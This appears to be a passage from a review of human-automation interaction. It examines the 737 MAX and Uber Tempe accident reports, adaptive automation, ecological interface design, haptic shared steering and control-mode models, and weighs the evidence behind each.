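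### Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights a faulty reading triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that Boeing had added because the aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions. MCAS lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. The original version acted when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and either of two sensors showed the wings at too steep an angle. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

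The US National Transportation Safety Board examined how Boeing had judged the risk and published its findings in September 2019 in a set of recommendations, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, which relies on the preliminary reports of the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators. Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, correct it at once without exceptional skill or strength, and then follow a memorised procedure to switch off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser and adjust, or trim, the aircraft by hand. On this basis Boeing classed a false activation as "major", two grades below "catastrophic".

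Boeing had tested these assumptions with pilots in a simulator. The engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavier and noticed the nose drop. But they did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. On the accident flights the sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The accident crews therefore faced several problems that did not obviously belong together, instead of the single problem with clear signs that Boeing had tested.

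The Lion Air crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements over about six minutes, but did not fully correct the last few. A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several movements, that captain switched off the electric trim, switched it on again, saw the problem return and switched it off for the rest of the flight, and the crew landed safely.

The Ethiopian crew discussed the same switches and apparently used them. But the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before the crash they made two brief electric adjustments, which suggests they had turned the power back on. MCAS acted again five seconds later, and the aircraft dived.

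The clearest physical finding concerns the forces on the control column. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, let manufacturers assume that pilots would trim away heavy forces immediately, so that the forces would not last for "any significant duration". Estimating the load on a pilot's arms therefore depended on estimating how quickly the pilot would understand the problem. This dependence is the weakness in having one specialist check strength and another check understanding, which defenders of the functional model find sensible. With the electric trim off, pilots also have to turn the trim wheel by hand. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) did not examine how much effort this takes, so its findings cannot show whether the Ethiopian crew could have corrected the trim that way.

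A better functional analysis would probably have caught the main problem by starting from a failed sensor instead of a moving stabiliser and listing every sign the crew would receive. The NTSB similarly asked the FAA to make Boeing and other manufacturers consider all the alerts that might accompany a fault. It cited research showing that competing alerts can overload people and narrow their attention. This explanation relies only on the concepts of attention and workload.

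Boeing had not done this analysis, and the FAA's guidance had not clearly required it. As early as 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had found the existing methods for assessing human error unsatisfactory. Even a fuller analysis would have had to allow for differences between crews, because three crews responded to similar faults in three different ways. It would also have had to count bad data as a failure. MCAS worked as programmed, so it would not count as an automation failure under the narrow definition that researchers disputed in 2024.

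### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software drove the car along a mapped route. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency.

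The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains that the design depended heavily on the operator. If the software detected an emergency that called for hard braking, it held off for one second, because Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms, and it did not alert the operator during that second. Uber also had Volvo's own emergency braking switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's later simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

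| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and never predicts that she will cross | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and starts the one-second delay | Looks up at about 1 second |
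| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The operator's phone was streaming a television programme. She looked down towards where she had put it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, including 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond, whereas the alert left her a fifth of a second.

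Researchers who use the functional model had long predicted this kind of failure, as Bainbridge's warning about monitoring shows. The operator had been on public roads for about 39 minutes, on a route she had already completed 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB cites experiments showing that people detect failures less well when a machine rarely fails. An ordinary functional analysis would have identified this risk and flagged an emergency design that withheld the alert until just before impact.

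A lapse of vigilance does not by itself make someone watch television at the wheel, which Uber's rules prohibited. Whether operators obeyed the rule depended partly on whether anyone checked. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, and Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings, and she had received a performance award a few months before the crash. Uber's group had no safety department or formal safety plan at the time.

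Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Until the autumn of 2017, one watched the road while the other sat alongside with a laptop and noted unusual events. Uber then installed a tablet to make note-taking easier and gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more test cars. The remaining operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet and had no colleague beside her. Yet the change looks reasonable as function allocation, because the tablet had taken over part of the second person's work.

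The NTSB regarded the second operator as a safeguard who could spot a hazard and remind the driver of her duties, but it had no data on either benefit. Research on social loafing gives some reason to doubt that a second operator would help spot hazards, because Skitka's pairs of students missed about as many events as students working alone. The benefit of reminding the driver is more plausible, since few people would watch a programme while sitting next to a colleague who is also supposed to be watching the road. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor.

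### How far to trust the reports

Investigators know the outcome, which can make the right action look more obvious than it was. The BEA guards against this by reconstructing what the pilots could see and hear and asking whether a different crew would probably have responded in the same way. It concludes that the initial surprise and the lack of response to the first brief stall warning were not specific to this crew. The NTSB relies more on hindsight when it allows an attentive operator two to four seconds, because its investigators knew which dark figure mattered.

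Investigators also look for things that someone can change, which the BEA gives as the final aim of its work on human factors. This aim is good for preventing accidents, but it leads investigators to favour causes that have a remedy, such as a missing message or a gap in training, over a pilot's private worry. The form of the verdict also matters. The BEA listed a succession of events and a long set of factors behind them, a style that the aviation news service FlightGlobal called unusual. In the Tempe case, the NTSB named the operator's failure to watch as the probable cause and put the company's failings second. The same facts would have supported the reverse order, naming the company as the cause for putting one unsupervised person in the car.

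Accident reports rarely compare the accident with operations that went well. In its investigation of flight 447, the BEA made a partial comparison with 17 other events in which speed readings had failed in similar conditions. Those crews also rarely used the procedure for unreliable speed readings, and many thought the stall warning made no sense, so these reactions alone cannot explain the crash. Flight 447 differed in its prolonged climb, the part of the pilots' behaviour that the BEA found hardest to explain.

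The previous Lion Air flight is a closer comparison because it involved the same aircraft and the same fault. But one successful crew is not enough to tell whether skill, luck or some difference in the circumstances saved the flight. For Tempe, the NTSB's figures on where the operator looked cover only the crash trip. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and without knowing how often operators looked away on the other trips, nobody can say how much her inattention raised the risk.

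Investigators also bring their own model of the operator. The BEA says a crew should detect an anomaly, make sense of it, change priorities and act, which is close to the stages of the functional model. It treats emotion mainly as something that weakens memory and judgement. But the BEA had no measurements of either pilot's bodily state, and inferred shock from the control movements, the recorded voices and the circumstances. Its report is good evidence that the planned response broke down, but weak evidence that emotion caused the breakdown or acts only as a disturbance.

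The NTSB explains the Tempe operator's behaviour as "automation complacency", and calls her long distraction a typical effect of it. Yet the streaming records show that she started the programme at 9.16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road and before the software had driven her anywhere that evening. Dozens of uneventful trips may have made her complacent, but boredom or knowing that nobody checked the cameras would fit the records equally well. Without other evidence, explaining her distraction by complacency risks the circular reasoning that Flach described.

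The work on the 737 MAX largely avoids this difficulty. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that the recommendations did not analyse the pilots' actions. They compare what Boeing assumed pilots would do with what the crews did, which requires no theory of why. The main finding is therefore more secure than the explanations of behaviour in the other two reports, although it reveals less about the operator.

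Airlines already collect some of the missing comparison data. After flight 447 crashed, Air France searched its recorded flight data and found six more cases of unreliable airspeed that its pilots had not filed as safety reports. Such data can show how often crews meet a fault and how they fly through it, but seldom what the pilots understood or said to one another. The BEA notes that investigators often have no cockpit voice recording of an incident that ended safely.

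## Models that bring bodily state, perception and touch into design

De Winter and Dodou complained that engineers cannot build anything from the critics' theories, and some researchers have tried to address this. Fass and the developers of adaptive automation keep the functional model but add emotion or bodily state to it. Ecological interface design starts from the process instead of the person, and gives operators a direct view of the process's physical limits. In haptic shared control, the driver's hands and the machine's motor act on the same steering wheel. The amount of evidence for these approaches varies widely.

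### Adding emotion to the list of functions

Fass describes anyone who works with a machine by four functions: perception, decision-making, action and control. In Fass's model, emotion affects all four. Perception covers sight, hearing, touch and the sense of one's own body. Decision-making draws on both reasoning and emotion. Action is mostly gesture and voice. Control keeps behaviour in line with the person's goals, and depends on attention, fatigue, stress, expertise and trust in colleagues.

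The scheme is meant for analysing simulations. The analyst writes down what the prescribed task should produce from a given input and compares this with what the person did. If the two match, Fass concludes that the person carried out the prescribed function. If they differ, the analyst asks which function failed and what triggered the failure, including any organisational causes.

Fass gives the example of an operator told to move a red lever down when a beep sounds. The operator has to hear the beep (perception), remember the instruction (decision), find the red lever (perception), pull it down (action) and feel that the job is done (control). Fass imagines a trial in which the beep sounds but the lever never moves. The analyst then asks, function by function, why there was no perception, no decision, no action or no control.

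These questions would make an analyst more systematic, but none of them is about emotion, the scheme's main addition. Suppose the operator heard the beep, remembered the instruction and saw the lever, but was afraid of shutting down the plant by mistake. An analyst could classify this case under decision, which draws on emotion, or under control, which stress affects. A designer could not tell from either label whether to change the lever, the training or the penalty for a needless shutdown. The matching rule would also pass an operator who missed the beep but copied a colleague, since the lever came down.

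Fass reports no trial of the scheme, only the kinds of measure that future experiments would collect. Fass's own criticism of disembodied models also applies to the scheme, because it still starts by dividing the operator into functions that a computer program could also have, and it treats emotion as an influence on them. Fass partly admits this by warning that the answers to the four questions are "not only analytical and functional", and then calls for a theory of person and machine as one hybrid organism, with a basis in biology. Such a theory would break with the functional model, but Fass does not explain how anyone would model, validate or certify such a system.

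### Automation that responds to the operator's state

Adaptive automation changes its share of the work as the operator's state changes, whereas most automation does the same share whether the operator is fresh or exhausted. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual approach. Sensors record signals such as heart rhythm, pupil size and direction of gaze, and software uses them to estimate workload, fatigue or alertness. If the estimate rises above an upper threshold, the machine takes over a task. If it falls below a lower one, the machine hands a task back. This should keep the operator busy enough to stay alert without being overloaded.

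Vogl and colleagues, at the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, consider it infeasible at present to turn raw bodily signals into reliable decisions about automation, because the signals are noisy and vary between people. Their experiment instead used a computer model that calculated workload from the tasks on the screen. The model had a score for each of 192 combinations of tasks, so it could estimate the workload of the last ten seconds and project it five seconds ahead. The researchers recorded heart activity and pupil size only as outcomes. The experiment is therefore about how an adaptive system should hand tasks over, and leaves open whether a machine can sense when to do so.

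Twenty-four Army aviators, with about 2,600 flight hours each on average, did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator. They put out warning lights, answered radio calls, kept a drifting circle on a target and kept two fuel tanks near a set level. The automation could do any of these, though only to a standard of about 80 per cent (85 for the circle). The experiment varied two features of the system:

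- With voluntary handovers, a switch changed colour to suggest automating a task or taking it back, and the pilot decided. With forced handovers, the software made the change itself.
- With the transparent display, an extra panel gave the estimated workload and the thresholds. With the opaque display, pilots saw only the switches.

Each pilot worked for ten minutes under each of the four combinations. The researchers tested situation awareness with the freezing method and tracked where the pilots looked.

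| Average result | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Understanding the situation (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Predicting what comes next (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Gaze on the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

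Voluntary handovers produced the clearest benefit. Pilots scored about 0.2 higher on questions that tested their understanding, a large difference (p < 0.001). One question was which tasks the machine had recently taken over, and pilots who had made that decision themselves would naturally remember it better. Wickens gave the same reason for expecting automated decisions to weaken situation awareness, so the functional model can explain this result.

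Vogl and colleagues also conclude that voluntary handovers built trust. Their main evidence is that pilots spent less time watching tasks that the machine was doing, but the difference was significant only for the fuel task, and the pilots' answers to a trust questionnaire did not differ reliably. Complacent operators also watch less. With a machine that reaches only 80 per cent, some of the extra watching under forced handovers may have been sensible.

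Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display panel raised workload and impaired multitasking, and that pilots predicted events better without it. But on average, the pilots in their data multitasked and predicted events better with the panel, and their own workload ratings hardly differed. A reversed sign in the analysis might explain the contradiction, because it first merged ten workload measures into a few statistical components whose positive and negative directions are arbitrary. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the recommendation to hide the panel in demanding phases of flight has little support.

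Nobody in the experiment worked without adaptive automation or with a fixed amount of it. The gain over a conventional design is therefore unknown.

A study with no adaptive system gives better evidence that bodily state matters. In *Comparative analysis of machine-learning methods for prediction of pilot performance*, Gambiraža, Popović and colleagues (2026) measured how the hearts, breathing, skin and muscles of 15 military cadets responded to startling sounds, and tested the cadets' attention and memory. In a separate session, the cadets flew a simulated fighter through unexpected gusts and thunder. The researchers then predicted each cadet's error in holding the required pitch, using models trained on data from the other 14. Predictions from a simple regression correlated with the real errors at about 0.70, and those from the best machine-learning method at about 0.75.

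Startle reactions and recovery from stress, which a purely mental model of the operator leaves out, contributed more to these predictions than the cognitive scores did. With only 15 people, however, a correlation of 0.70 is compatible with a true value from roughly 0.3 to 0.9. The measurements also describe lasting differences between cadets. An air force might use them to select or train pilots, but an aircraft could not use them to detect that its pilot is in difficulty at a given moment.

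Pereira and colleagues surveyed 39 papers and found no publicly documented and validated system that connects live sensing of factory workers with decisions about their tasks and with feedback from the workers. Parts of such a system exist. One network of wearable sensors predicted fatigue in 43 workers at a real plant, but its models did much worse on a different demographic group. Some robots adapt their own behaviour to a person's mental load but do not change the work schedule. Companies may have unpublished systems that the survey could not cover.

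Adaptive automation might step in when an operator is tense for a good reason, even if its sensors are perfect. Voluntary handovers offer some protection because the operator can refuse the help.

### Showing the physical limits of a process

Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen's *Ecological interface design* (1992) starts from the process that operators control. The important properties of a modern plant, such as the energy stored in a boiler, are invisible to the naked eye, and control rooms traditionally gave each sensor its own indicator. The paper proposes a framework for replacing that arrangement with displays that let operators see the physical limits and relations that govern the process.

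A tank illustrates the difference. Liquid cannot appear or vanish, so

change in contents per second = inflow − outflow

If 8 units flow in each second and 5 flow out, the contents should rise by 3 a second. If they rise by only 1, then 2 units a second are leaving by an unintended route. A conventional display shows one number each for inflow, outflow and contents, so the operator has to subtract the flows, remember the earlier level, work out how fast it is rising and notice that the two rates differ.

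A level alarm might not help. If the tank contains 400 units and the alarms are set at 300 and 500, nothing sounds for 100 seconds, and the alarm that then sounds is for a high level, although the tank is leaking. An ecological display might draw the two flows as bars above and below the tank, joined at their ends by a line whose slope shows the expected rise. A marker beside it would follow the actual rise. When the marker's movement doesn't match the slope, the operator can see the fault without doing any arithmetic.

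To find relations like this one, the designer analyses the process at several levels, usually the five that Rasmussen distinguished.

| Level | What the designer records for the tank |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Supply the next stage without overflowing or running dry |
| Physical laws and balances | Contents change by inflow minus outflow |
| General processes | Pumping in, storing, draining |
| Equipment and its condition | Pump running, outlet valve half open |
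| Physical form | Size and position of the tank, pump, valve and pipes |

An operator moves down the table to find how the plant achieves something, and up to find why a part is there. When operators see the balance fail, they know there is a fault but not where it is, and they can work down to the processes and then to the equipment that might be responsible. The missing 2 units might be a leak, or the inflow meter might be reading 8 when only 6 units enter, or the outflow meter might be reading 5 when 7 units leave.

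The balance applies whatever the cause of a fault, so the display can reveal one that nobody predicted. This partly answers Dekker's objection that designers cannot foresee how automation will change people's work. They don't need to foresee each failure if they can display the law that every such failure breaks. But the display depends on accurate sensors. If each flow meter can be wrong by one unit, two errors in opposite directions would produce the same gap of 2 in a tank with no fault. On flight 447, a display that calculated the aircraft's energy from its airspeed would have lost its airspeed data when the pilots lost theirs.

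Vicente and Rasmussen still drew on the psychology of information processing, using Rasmussen's distinction between behaviour based on skill, rules and knowledge. Skilled people act on what they perceive without deliberating, as in ordinary steering. People following rules match a familiar sign to a familiar response. When neither is enough, they have to reason from what they know about the process, which is slow and effortful. An ecological display should support all three kinds of behaviour without forcing people to think harder than the task requires. In the tank example, the display lets the operator see what they would otherwise have to calculate.

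Ecological displays need not resemble one another. *What does an ecological interface look like* (2018) contrasts a display for DURESS, a simulated process with two reservoirs, with a flight display. The DURESS display uses balances of mass and energy, while the flight display uses the aircraft's potential and kinetic energy, because a pilot can trade height for speed. Both displays come from the same kind of analysis, which is easiest where firm physical laws govern the work. It is harder for a hospital ward's staffing or a bank's loan decisions, which have no conservation laws to display.

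### A trial with licensed nuclear crews

Earlier tests of ecological displays relied heavily on students and small simulated processes. Researchers from two Canadian universities and the Halden project therefore built such displays for the turbine side of a working boiling-water reactor and tested them with crews in a full-scale simulator. *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) reports how well the crews performed. The team included Jamieson and Skraaning, who later challenged the lumberjack model.

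Six licensed crews took part, and the results cover the turbine operator in each. The crews used three sets of displays. The traditional set reproduced the plant's original wall panels on computer screens. The advanced set kept the same plant diagrams but added small trend graphs and some combined graphics. The ecological set was designed from the analysis of the turbine systems. Alarms worked the same way in all three.

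Each crew went through six scenarios, three with faults covered by plant procedures and three with unfamiliar faults that no procedure could resolve. The researchers scored the first five to ten minutes, before any alarm sounded, separately from the 30 to 40 minutes of dealing with the trouble. Experts had written model solutions in advance, and an observer awarded up to three points for each step. The researchers then adjusted the scores for the operators' ratings of their workload.

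The ecological displays did markedly better than both other sets in only one of the four situations, when operators were monitoring for an unfamiliar fault before the first alarm. The differences between displays were negligible once the alarms had started, and also in the scenarios that procedures covered. The interaction between display, type of fault and phase was statistically significant (p = 0.02) and accounted for a modest 12 per cent of the variation in scores. Averaged over all four situations, the choice of display made no significant difference (p = 0.41).

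Still, the gain came where the theory gives most reason to expect it. As the tank example suggests, a display that reveals a broken balance is most useful before an alarm has told the operator that something is wrong. The theory also predicted an advantage in solving unfamiliar problems after the alarm, but none appeared. Each crew used each display on an unfamiliar fault only once, so the main finding compares six operators' scores in each condition. The observer could presumably also see which screens a crew was using. But the operators had used conventional displays for years and had only about seven hours of training for the experiment, so it is notable that the new displays did no measurable harm.

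In 2008, Catherine Burns and colleagues reported that the ecological displays gave operators better situation awareness than the traditional ones during events that the plant's designers and procedures had not allowed for. They found no such advantage when procedures applied, and advised pairing ecological displays with others built around specific tasks. In *Ecological Interface Design for Turbine Secondary Systems in a Nuclear Power Plant*, a thesis from the same project, however, Kwok found that crews with the new displays did about as well on three measures of awareness as crews with traditional ones. Kwok expected the benefit to come with more training. The two findings are compatible if the advantage was confined to unfamiliar events, because an overall comparison would dilute it.

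Later studies give ecological design some support. Anokhin (2017) reports considerable reductions in operators' mental load, reaction times and errors in a series of experiments at nuclear plants. Lau and colleagues cite a test in a full-scale petrochemical simulator whose results were consistent with many of the laboratory findings. None of this work examines frightened or exhausted operators. Ecological design improves what operators can perceive but, like the functional model, leaves out their emotions and bodily condition.

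### Feeling the machine through the steering wheel

Haptic shared control is an arrangement in which person and machine act on the same control at once and feel each other's forces. In a car, a motor on the steering column turns the wheel towards the angle that the software has chosen, while the driver holds the same wheel. In the simplest version,

guidance torque = stiffness × (machine's steering angle − driver's steering angle)

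With a stiffness of 0.3 newton-metres per degree and a gap of 6 degrees, the driver feels a torque, or turning force, of 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 newton-metres. The driver can hold the wheel still, push it further the other way, or let it move, which closes the gap and removes the torque. The stiffness therefore determines how much authority the machine has. At 0.1 newton-metres per degree, the same gap produces a torque of 0.6 newton-metres, and at 1.0 it produces 6, which is much harder to resist.

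Many lane-keeping systems switch off when the driver steers firmly enough. *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving* argues that this override gives drivers the impression that the automation can replace them, and may contribute to misuse. It compares shared control, in which the driver and the car steer together, to riding a horse: the rider gives directions through the reins while the horse watches its own footing. *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes two main forms of shared control. In haptic guidance, the driver feels the automation's input through the steering wheel. In the other form, the steering wheel has no mechanical link to the road wheels, and the car adds a correction to the driver's command that the driver may not feel.

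Shared control might reduce the loss of steering calibration that Mole and colleagues found, because the driver never stops handling the wheel. *Preparing drivers for dangerous situations* reports that, in simulator experiments on routine driving, shared control led to more accurate steering and car-following, steadier control and lower mental workload. *The Effect of Haptic Support Systems on Driver Performance*, a literature survey, found that continuous guidance generally improved performance over unaided driving. The size of the gain depends on the measure. Studies of guidance mostly measured the car's path, whereas studies of vibrating warnings measured the driver's reaction time, so the two kinds of support are hard to compare.

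The settings strongly affect the conflict between driver and machine. The formula above produces torque only after the two have drifted apart. A designer can add a second torque that helps to turn the wheel for the coming bend even when the gap is zero. *Effects and acceptance of haptic shared control design choices for car steering* describes a simulator study that varied this support, using a target path that cut corners moderately, as human drivers do. At the highest setting, the total conflict between the driver's torque and the machine's was 70 per cent lower than at the lowest. Both settings were versions of shared control, so this figure does not measure a gain over ordinary steering. Designers can also vary the wheel's stiffness according to how soon the car would leave its lane. In a simulator experiment with 14 people, this reduced conflict and workload compared with a permanently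 stiff wheel, while the driving stayed about as good.

### After-effects and conflicts

Low conflict is not always a good sign, because conflict falls both when driver and machine steer toward the same path and when the driver stops steering and leaves the steering to the motor. Suppose holding the car in a bend takes 3 newton-metres, and the machine supplies 1.8. The driver gets used to supplying the other 1.2. If the guidance suddenly stops, the driver still applies only 1.2, and the wheel begins to straighten until the driver reacts. Russell's drivers had a similar after-effect when their steering returned to normal.

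The literature survey identifies after-effects as a weakness of guidance systems and calls for long-term research on what drivers retain. *Preparing drivers for dangerous situations* argues that routine driving is the wrong test, since safety depends on what happens when driver and machine disagree, or when the guidance is wrong or disappears. It draws on training research showing that constant guidance can improve performance during practice while weakening what people learn. It proposes guiding drivers only when they stray beyond an acceptable margin, so that they steer for themselves the rest of the time.

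The formula also makes the machine resist the driver in an emergency. If a driver swerves 20 degrees away from the angle the machine has chosen, a stiffness of 0.3 produces 6 newton-metres of resistance. The resistance grows with the size of the swerve, so it is greatest when the driver swerves hard to avoid something the machine has missed. A designer can cap the torque, but a lower cap also weakens the guidance when the driver is mistaken.

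Maggi, Romano and Carsten (2020), in *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving*, studied conflict during the handover. Sixteen drivers in a simulator spent five minutes at a time searching for arrows on a laptop while the car drove itself on a motorway. Then either a recorded voice asked them to take over the steering, or they took over after completing a set number of searches. Some handovers returned control at once, while others kept some steering assistance for 2, 7 or 15 seconds, in some cases a strong torque that held the car in its lane.

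Drivers mostly went along with the strong guidance when the car had asked them to take over, but fought it when they had started the handover themselves. Their average steering effort on the study's torque measure was 146 when they had started the handover, compared with 100 when the car had. With weak guidance or none, the figures were 92 and 87, and the difference was not significant. The same motor setting helped or hindered depending on who started the handover. Drivers who took over by choice also spent longer preparing, 9.5 seconds on average against 5.0, and made fewer small steering corrections afterwards.

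This resembles the Army pilots' better understanding when they chose the handovers themselves. The functional model can also express this difference, since the ten-level scale distinguishes a machine that suggests from one that acts. But the scale does not capture that drivers expressed the difference with their arms. Their steering torque varied with the kind of handover, yet on a questionnaire they rated their own authority over the steering about the same under every kind, and on average above the midpoint. A designer who relied on their ratings would have missed the conflict.

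Later in each run the drivers had to change lanes, sometimes with another car in their blind spot. Crashes were 50 per cent less common when the preceding stage of the handover had lasted 15 seconds instead of 2, and about a third less common than when it had lasted 7. These timings applied to every type of handover, including the one without steering assistance, so extra time with their hands on the wheel may have helped drivers more than the guidance did. The simulator also gave drivers a poor view to the side, so some had only the torque on the wheel to warn them of the other car. The crash result is a reason to hand over gradually, but it does not separate the effect of touch from that of extra time.

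## Models that take people and machines as one working system

The steering motor helped or hindered Maggi's drivers depending on who had started the handover, so the result can't be explained by looking at the driver or the motor alone. Several groups of researchers have concluded that designers should model the person and the machine as one system. On this view, how the two stay coordinated matters more than how tasks are divided between them.

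One argument for these models is that a machine can't simply be substituted for a person in one job, because automating that job changes the others. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) adds a point from the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon, that treating work purely as tasks to assign ignores the problem of coordination. For example, a plan might give the flight path to the pilot and engine power to a computer. Both could do their jobs well, but the plan leaves out how the pilot learns that the computer is about to reduce power.

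Levels of automation have a similar gap. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, distinguish how much a machine can do unaided from how much people let it do without their approval. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more than NASA allowed, and a large team of engineers directed them in detail because the consequences of a mistake would have been so serious. The opposite problem occurs when a machine is allowed to do more than it can do competently. Even when freedom and competence match, people may not understand what a capable machine is doing, and a single scale of autonomy does not measure that.

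### Keeping a process under control

Hollnagel and Woods's unit of analysis is the joint cognitive system, which consists of people and machines that keep control together. Their later definition of a cognitive system drops the 1983 reference to symbol manipulation. According to the University of St Andrews' *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, a cognitive system is any system that can change its behaviour on the basis of experience to meet "anti-entropic" needs, which roughly means keeping order despite disturbances. Most living organisms and some machines qualify, and Linköping University counts organisations too. In an airliner, the joint system usually includes both pilots, the automation and the aircraft's technical systems. As in Hutchins's cockpit study, an analyst can ask how the whole system noticed a fault without first deciding whether noticing is the pilots' job or the computer's.

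In Hollnagel's version of the control loop, the crew's understanding of the situation guides each action, and feedback from the process then changes that understanding. How well the crew keeps control depends largely on how much time they think they have. A wrong action uses up time and moves the goal further away, which leaves less time for the next decision, while a right one leaves more. Hollnagel divided the range from poor to good control into four modes.

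| Mode | Goals | Time, as the operators see it | Basis for choosing an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | One | Too little | Close to random |
| Opportunistic | One or two, competing | Just enough | Habit, or whatever stands out |
| Tactical | Several, within limits | Enough | Plans, rules and experience |
| Strategic | Several | Plenty | Predictions of what will happen |

An operator's control mode could affect what a display should show. Forecasts and alternatives suit strategic control, but someone in scrambled control may need to see one safe action. Feigh used the modes this way for a prototype system to support airline operations staff, described in *Incorporating multiple patterns of activity into the design of cognitive work support systems* (2011).

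### Do control modes predict performance?

In *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model*, Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues (2001) had 24 teams of four, mostly students, run a simulated gas network for about an hour. Each person controlled one area. Changes to the total flow were expensive, so teams did best when one member's increase offset another's decrease. In half the teams, the members shared a room. In the other half, they worked in separate rooms linked by telephone and video. A researcher watched the recordings and assigned each minute to a control mode.

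Hollnagel had predicted that people move through the control modes in order, and 275 of the 280 mode changes that Stanton and colleagues counted were between neighbouring modes. Teams that shared a room spent more time in tactical control than one of the two groups of separated teams, and less time in scrambled control than the other. In some separated teams, nobody spoke for the first several minutes.

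The orderly movement is weaker support than it looks, because people who rate a continuous recording on an ordered scale tend to give each minute a rating close to the last. Stanton and colleagues also assumed, without testing it, that teams in tactical control ran the network better.

Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*, compared control modes with performance, using airline crews in a full-flight simulator. In the first of two experiments, Boeing 747 crews had to abandon a landing because of wind and poor visibility. The autopilot then stopped following the heading they had set, and a bird strike destroyed one engine and damaged two more. Industry experts scored each crew on the share of desirable actions it took. Separately, two researchers judged the control mode of nine crews in each phase.

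While they were dealing with the engines, the three crews in mainly tactical or strategic control carried out an average of 62 per cent of the desirable actions, compared with 34 per cent for the other six. On the second approach, the averages were 63 per cent for six crews and 25 per cent for three. The better crews often gave themselves more time, for instance by delaying the landing until they had run the procedures.

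Woltjer and colleagues did no statistical tests on these figures, because they did not regard the two scores as comparable measures. They had also picked the nine crews from near the top and bottom of the experts' ranking, which exaggerates any association. And the two judgements overlap, because a crew earned points for reviewing the aircraft's status and its options, and reviewing things in detail is part of what makes a crew "tactical". Flach's complaint about complacency applies here in a milder form.

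The second experiment has a similar problem. Crews of an Airbus A330 left Amsterdam, had trouble with one engine's oil temperature, and were then struck by lightning, which upset the thrust controls. Bad weather was approaching Amsterdam. The four crews that scored best on anticipation all diverted to Brussels. Four of the other five landed at Amsterdam, and the fifth tried twice there before going to Brussels. Woltjer and colleagues found that the lower-scoring crews tended to get stuck on short-term problems such as the engines, or decided quickly with little information. But one of the six points for anticipation was for not landing at Amsterdam. Without that point, the weakest of the four best crews ties with one of the other five.

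Woltjer and colleagues offer the control modes as an alternative to mental workload and situation awareness, but the modes may depend on something very like workload. Kim, Stanslaski and Dorneich tested this in *Adaptive Decision-Making Under Pressure* (2026). Planning ahead was associated with better performance on complex tasks when people felt they had spare mental capacity, but performance fell when they tried to plan without it. Telling a struggling crew to be more strategic could therefore worsen its performance.

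### What a machine needs to be a team member

Control modes describe how well a crew and its automation are doing, but they give a designer little idea of what to build. Teamwork models are meant to fill this gap by describing what people need from one another when they work together, and then whether a machine could provide it.

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, set out four requirements. The members of a team must:

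- agree, often tacitly, to work together, which includes correcting misunderstandings and warning the others before dropping out;
- be able to predict one another's actions;
- be able to redirect one another as conditions change;
- maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share.

Common ground takes effort even among people with good equipment. During an army exercise, an important event appeared on the staff's shared display, but the brigade commander still telephoned one officer to make sure he had noticed, because the display could not show who had looked at it.

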